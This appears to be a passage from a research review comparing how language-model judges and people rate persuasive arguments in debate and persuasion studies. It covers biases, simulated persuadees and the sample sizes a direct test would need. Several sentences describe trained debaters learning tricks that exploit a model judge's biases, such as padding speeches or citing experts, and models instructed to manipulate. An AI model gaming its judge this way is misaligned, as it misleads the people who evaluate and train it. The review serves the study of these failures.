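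A high correlation between a model judge's ratings and people's also doesn't guarantee that the judge will remain a good substitute for people during training. The correlation is measured on ordinary arguments, but training rewards unusual ones that the judge overrates. For example, Arnesen and colleagues' consultant seems to have learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge it trained with.

### Do both audiences rank persuaders alike?

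In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, two law graduates compared arguments by the same models that had argued before model judges. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, and it was also the most persuasive to the model judges. GPT-4o was consistently the least persuasive to the model judges, but neither graduate ranked it last. The graduates agreed so little with each other that the lower part of their rankings may be mostly noise. They were also guessing which argument would persuade a judge, rather than reporting a change in their own opinion.

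What an audience is asked to judge matters as much as who is in the audience. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) ranked 13 people and nine versions of language models on subjective and logical persuasiveness. The model versions took the first nine places in the subjective ranking, but a person came first in the logical ranking and people held six of its top ten places. Letting a model look up documents or work with other models improved its subjective ranking but sometimes lowered its logical one.

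A debate judge decides which side argued better, while a persuadee reports their own opinion, so the two could favour different persuaders even if both were human. To find out how much depends on whether the audience is a model or a person, researchers would have to ask both the same question.

### Shared and separate biases

Khan and colleagues looked for four biases in their model judges and collected some comparable evidence about people:

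| Bias | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Preferred longer speeches, even when they were worse | Similarly accurate with short and long speeches; 9 of 16 found longer ones easier to judge |
| Position | About as strong as in people for GPT-4-Turbo, much stronger for GPT-3.5 | Small for debates, larger when they had no arguments to read |
| Confidence | Too confident | Not confident enough |
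| Agreement | Sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to | Seldom trusted a wrong consultant without plausible evidence |

The figures on length don't settle whether people share that bias toward the longer speech, because they measure how accurate judges are with long speeches, not which of two speeches they prefer. In opinion conversations, limiting the AI to shorter and slower replies made it less persuasive, but the limit also removed many of its facts. A debater that learned to pad its speeches might therefore do better with a model judge but no better with people, who respond to the content of the extra words.

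In 74 percent of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. They had agreed with the consultant despite having no plausible evidence in only 14 percent of them. Untrained GPT-4-Turbo sided with Arnesen and colleagues' consultants much more often than the evidence justified. Exploiting that tendency to agree would be a poor way to persuade people, but leaving out inconvenient facts should work on both people and models.

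Quotations seem to matter to both human and model judges. In a survey, 81 percent of the human judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations, and model judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote. Rebuttal may matter more to people than to models. In 26 percent of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater defending the correct answer had failed to respond properly to its opponent.

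But models and people respond differently to several features of style. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, models gave more weight than people to signs of credibility and less to emotional appeals, and assertive language swayed people more. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found that appeals to authority were associated with smaller changes in people's opinions. The association held for 32 of their own participants and for 750 people in the earlier debates with GPT-4. These are only correlations, but a debater that learned to cite experts to persuade a model judge could become less persuasive to the public.

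Biases matter most when they are consistent. When Khan and colleagues took the majority of several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts on each debate, the model's errors fell by 19 percent. Combining the verdicts of up to six people, weighted by their confidence, raised human accuracy from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent, removing more than half of the errors. In consultancy, taking a majority made the model judge slightly less accurate.

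A single model judge tends to repeat its mistakes, and training can exploit a repeated mistake thousands of times. Because different people make different mistakes, a trick that works on that judge could fail with most people. This compares one model with many people, though, and a panel of different models might also make more varied mistakes.

### Models in place of persuadees

Testing persuaders on models is cheap, and some researchers have used models in place of both the judge and the person being persuaded. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had ten models try to reverse another model's opinion. The listening model moved in the intended direction in 82 to 99 percent of conversations. People are much harder to persuade. When Moore and colleagues had GPT-5 argue with people, about half of the participants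 barely changed their opinion.

The ten models also tried to influence how a model voted. Their rankings on the two tasks were only moderately similar (rank correlation 0.47, calculated from the published averages). Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second to Gemini 3 Pro at changing opinions but seventh at influencing votes. The rankings differed this much even though the audience was a model in both tasks, so differences between results with models and results with people may not all come from the audience.

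In the 2025 edition of the Shanghai report, models talked with people about nine controversial topics, and more capable models were more persuasive. In 2026 the listeners were models, and GPT-5.2 produced the smallest average shift of opinion and the fewest successful votes, although it was among the most capable of the ten models tested. It may have been less willing to manipulate, or less suited to this kind of listener. The laboratory tested these ten only on other models, so they could rank quite differently with people.

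A model's resistance to persuasion also depends on its training. The laboratory trained two small models on 9,566 records of human behaviour, including how people resist persuasion, and rewarded them for keeping their opinions. The average shift in opinion fell by 62 percent in one model and 49 percent in the other. A persuader may therefore succeed with a model only because that model wasn't trained to keep its opinions.

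### A simulator tested against people

Moore and colleagues checked whether simulated persuadees change their minds in the way people do. Their human participants talked with GPT-5 and rated their belief again after each of its messages. The researchers then compared three simulators, all based on language models:

- A plain model played the persuadee.
- A second model played the persuadee but also had a description of how the relevant beliefs were connected.
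- A third simulator stored its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. It split each message into separate claims, let each claim raise or lower the beliefs it concerned, and recalculated the rest. A language model then wrote the reply.

The third simulator scored 81 out of 100 for how human its behaviour looked, about the same as real people, who scored 80. The other two simulators scored about 64. But a language model gave these scores, so they depend partly on what that model classes as human behaviour.

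A test with a deliberately bad persuader, which only repeated that the statement was true, or that it was false, is easier to interpret. The plain model moved about 8 points further for this persuader than for GPT-5, the model with the description moved about 10 points further, and the third simulator moved about 7 points less.

In one case, the persuader had to argue against letting governments censor the internet. The plain model's rating stayed at about 3 out of 100 after GPT-5's arguments but rose from 3 to 92 after bare repetition.

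The choice of simulator also changed the ranking of persuaders. Moore and colleagues compared five leading models with the repeating persuader, which came second of six with the plain model, first with the model that had the description, and last with the Bayesian network. They didn't test all six persuaders on people, so we don't know whether the Bayesian network's ranking is right. But the other two rankings put repetition above at least four of the five leading models, which is very unlikely to be true of people. Training a persuader on either of those two simulators could teach it to repeat itself.

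Even a model's own reports of its opinion can be inconsistent. In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) had pairs of models hold 480 conversations about the causes of climate change. After each round, the listener rated its opinion from 0 to 6. The researchers also kept a second score, which changed whenever the listener accepted or rejected an argument. The two scores matched only 33 percent of the time and differed by 1.5 points on average.

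How much ratings changed depended heavily on which model was listening. GPT-6 Luna hardly changed its rating whichever model it talked to, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite moved by 0.6 to 0.9 points on average. Telling the other model to manipulate and persuade had no consistent effect. With only one topic and two models, the exact numbers may not generalise, but researchers who tested a model's persuasiveness only on Luna would reach a different conclusion from those who tested it only on Gemini.

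A model judge can be a better stand-in for people when it is trained on data from people who changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model this way, and it made open models more persuasive to new participants, though it helped commercial models much less.

### How large would a direct test have to be?

To find out whether debate training makes a model more persuasive to the public, researchers could have people talk with either the trained model or the original. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcomes within each group and δ the difference they want to detect. Each group then needs about

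n = 16σ² / δ²

conversations. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 15.7, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With an assumed standard deviation of 20 points, the numbers are:

| Difference to detect | Conversations per group |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,400 |
| 2 points | 1,600 |
| 4 points | 400 |

Halving the difference a test must detect quadruples the number of conversations it needs. Human debaters give a rough idea of the size of difference to test for, since they moved opinions by 1.1 points more than selected laypeople and 3.6 points more than random ones. Detecting a difference of 1.1 points would take about 5,300 conversations per group, and 3.6 points about 500. Adding a third group, for a model with the same amount of training on something else, would bring the larger test to about 16,000 conversations, a fifth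 of the number of participants in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Finding out whether people share a model judge's preferences would be far cheaper. Arnesen and colleagues' trained debater beat its untrained version in 82.5 percent of debates before a model judge. Suppose people would prefer it in only 60 percent. Only one win rate needs measuring, and the comparison is with a fixed 50 percent, so 8 replaces 16 in the formula. The variance of a single verdict is 0.25:

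n = 8 × 0.25 / 0.1² = 200

About 200 debates would be enough, with the sides balanced and one human verdict on each. Khan and colleagues collected more than twice as many verdicts on their two weaker debaters alone.
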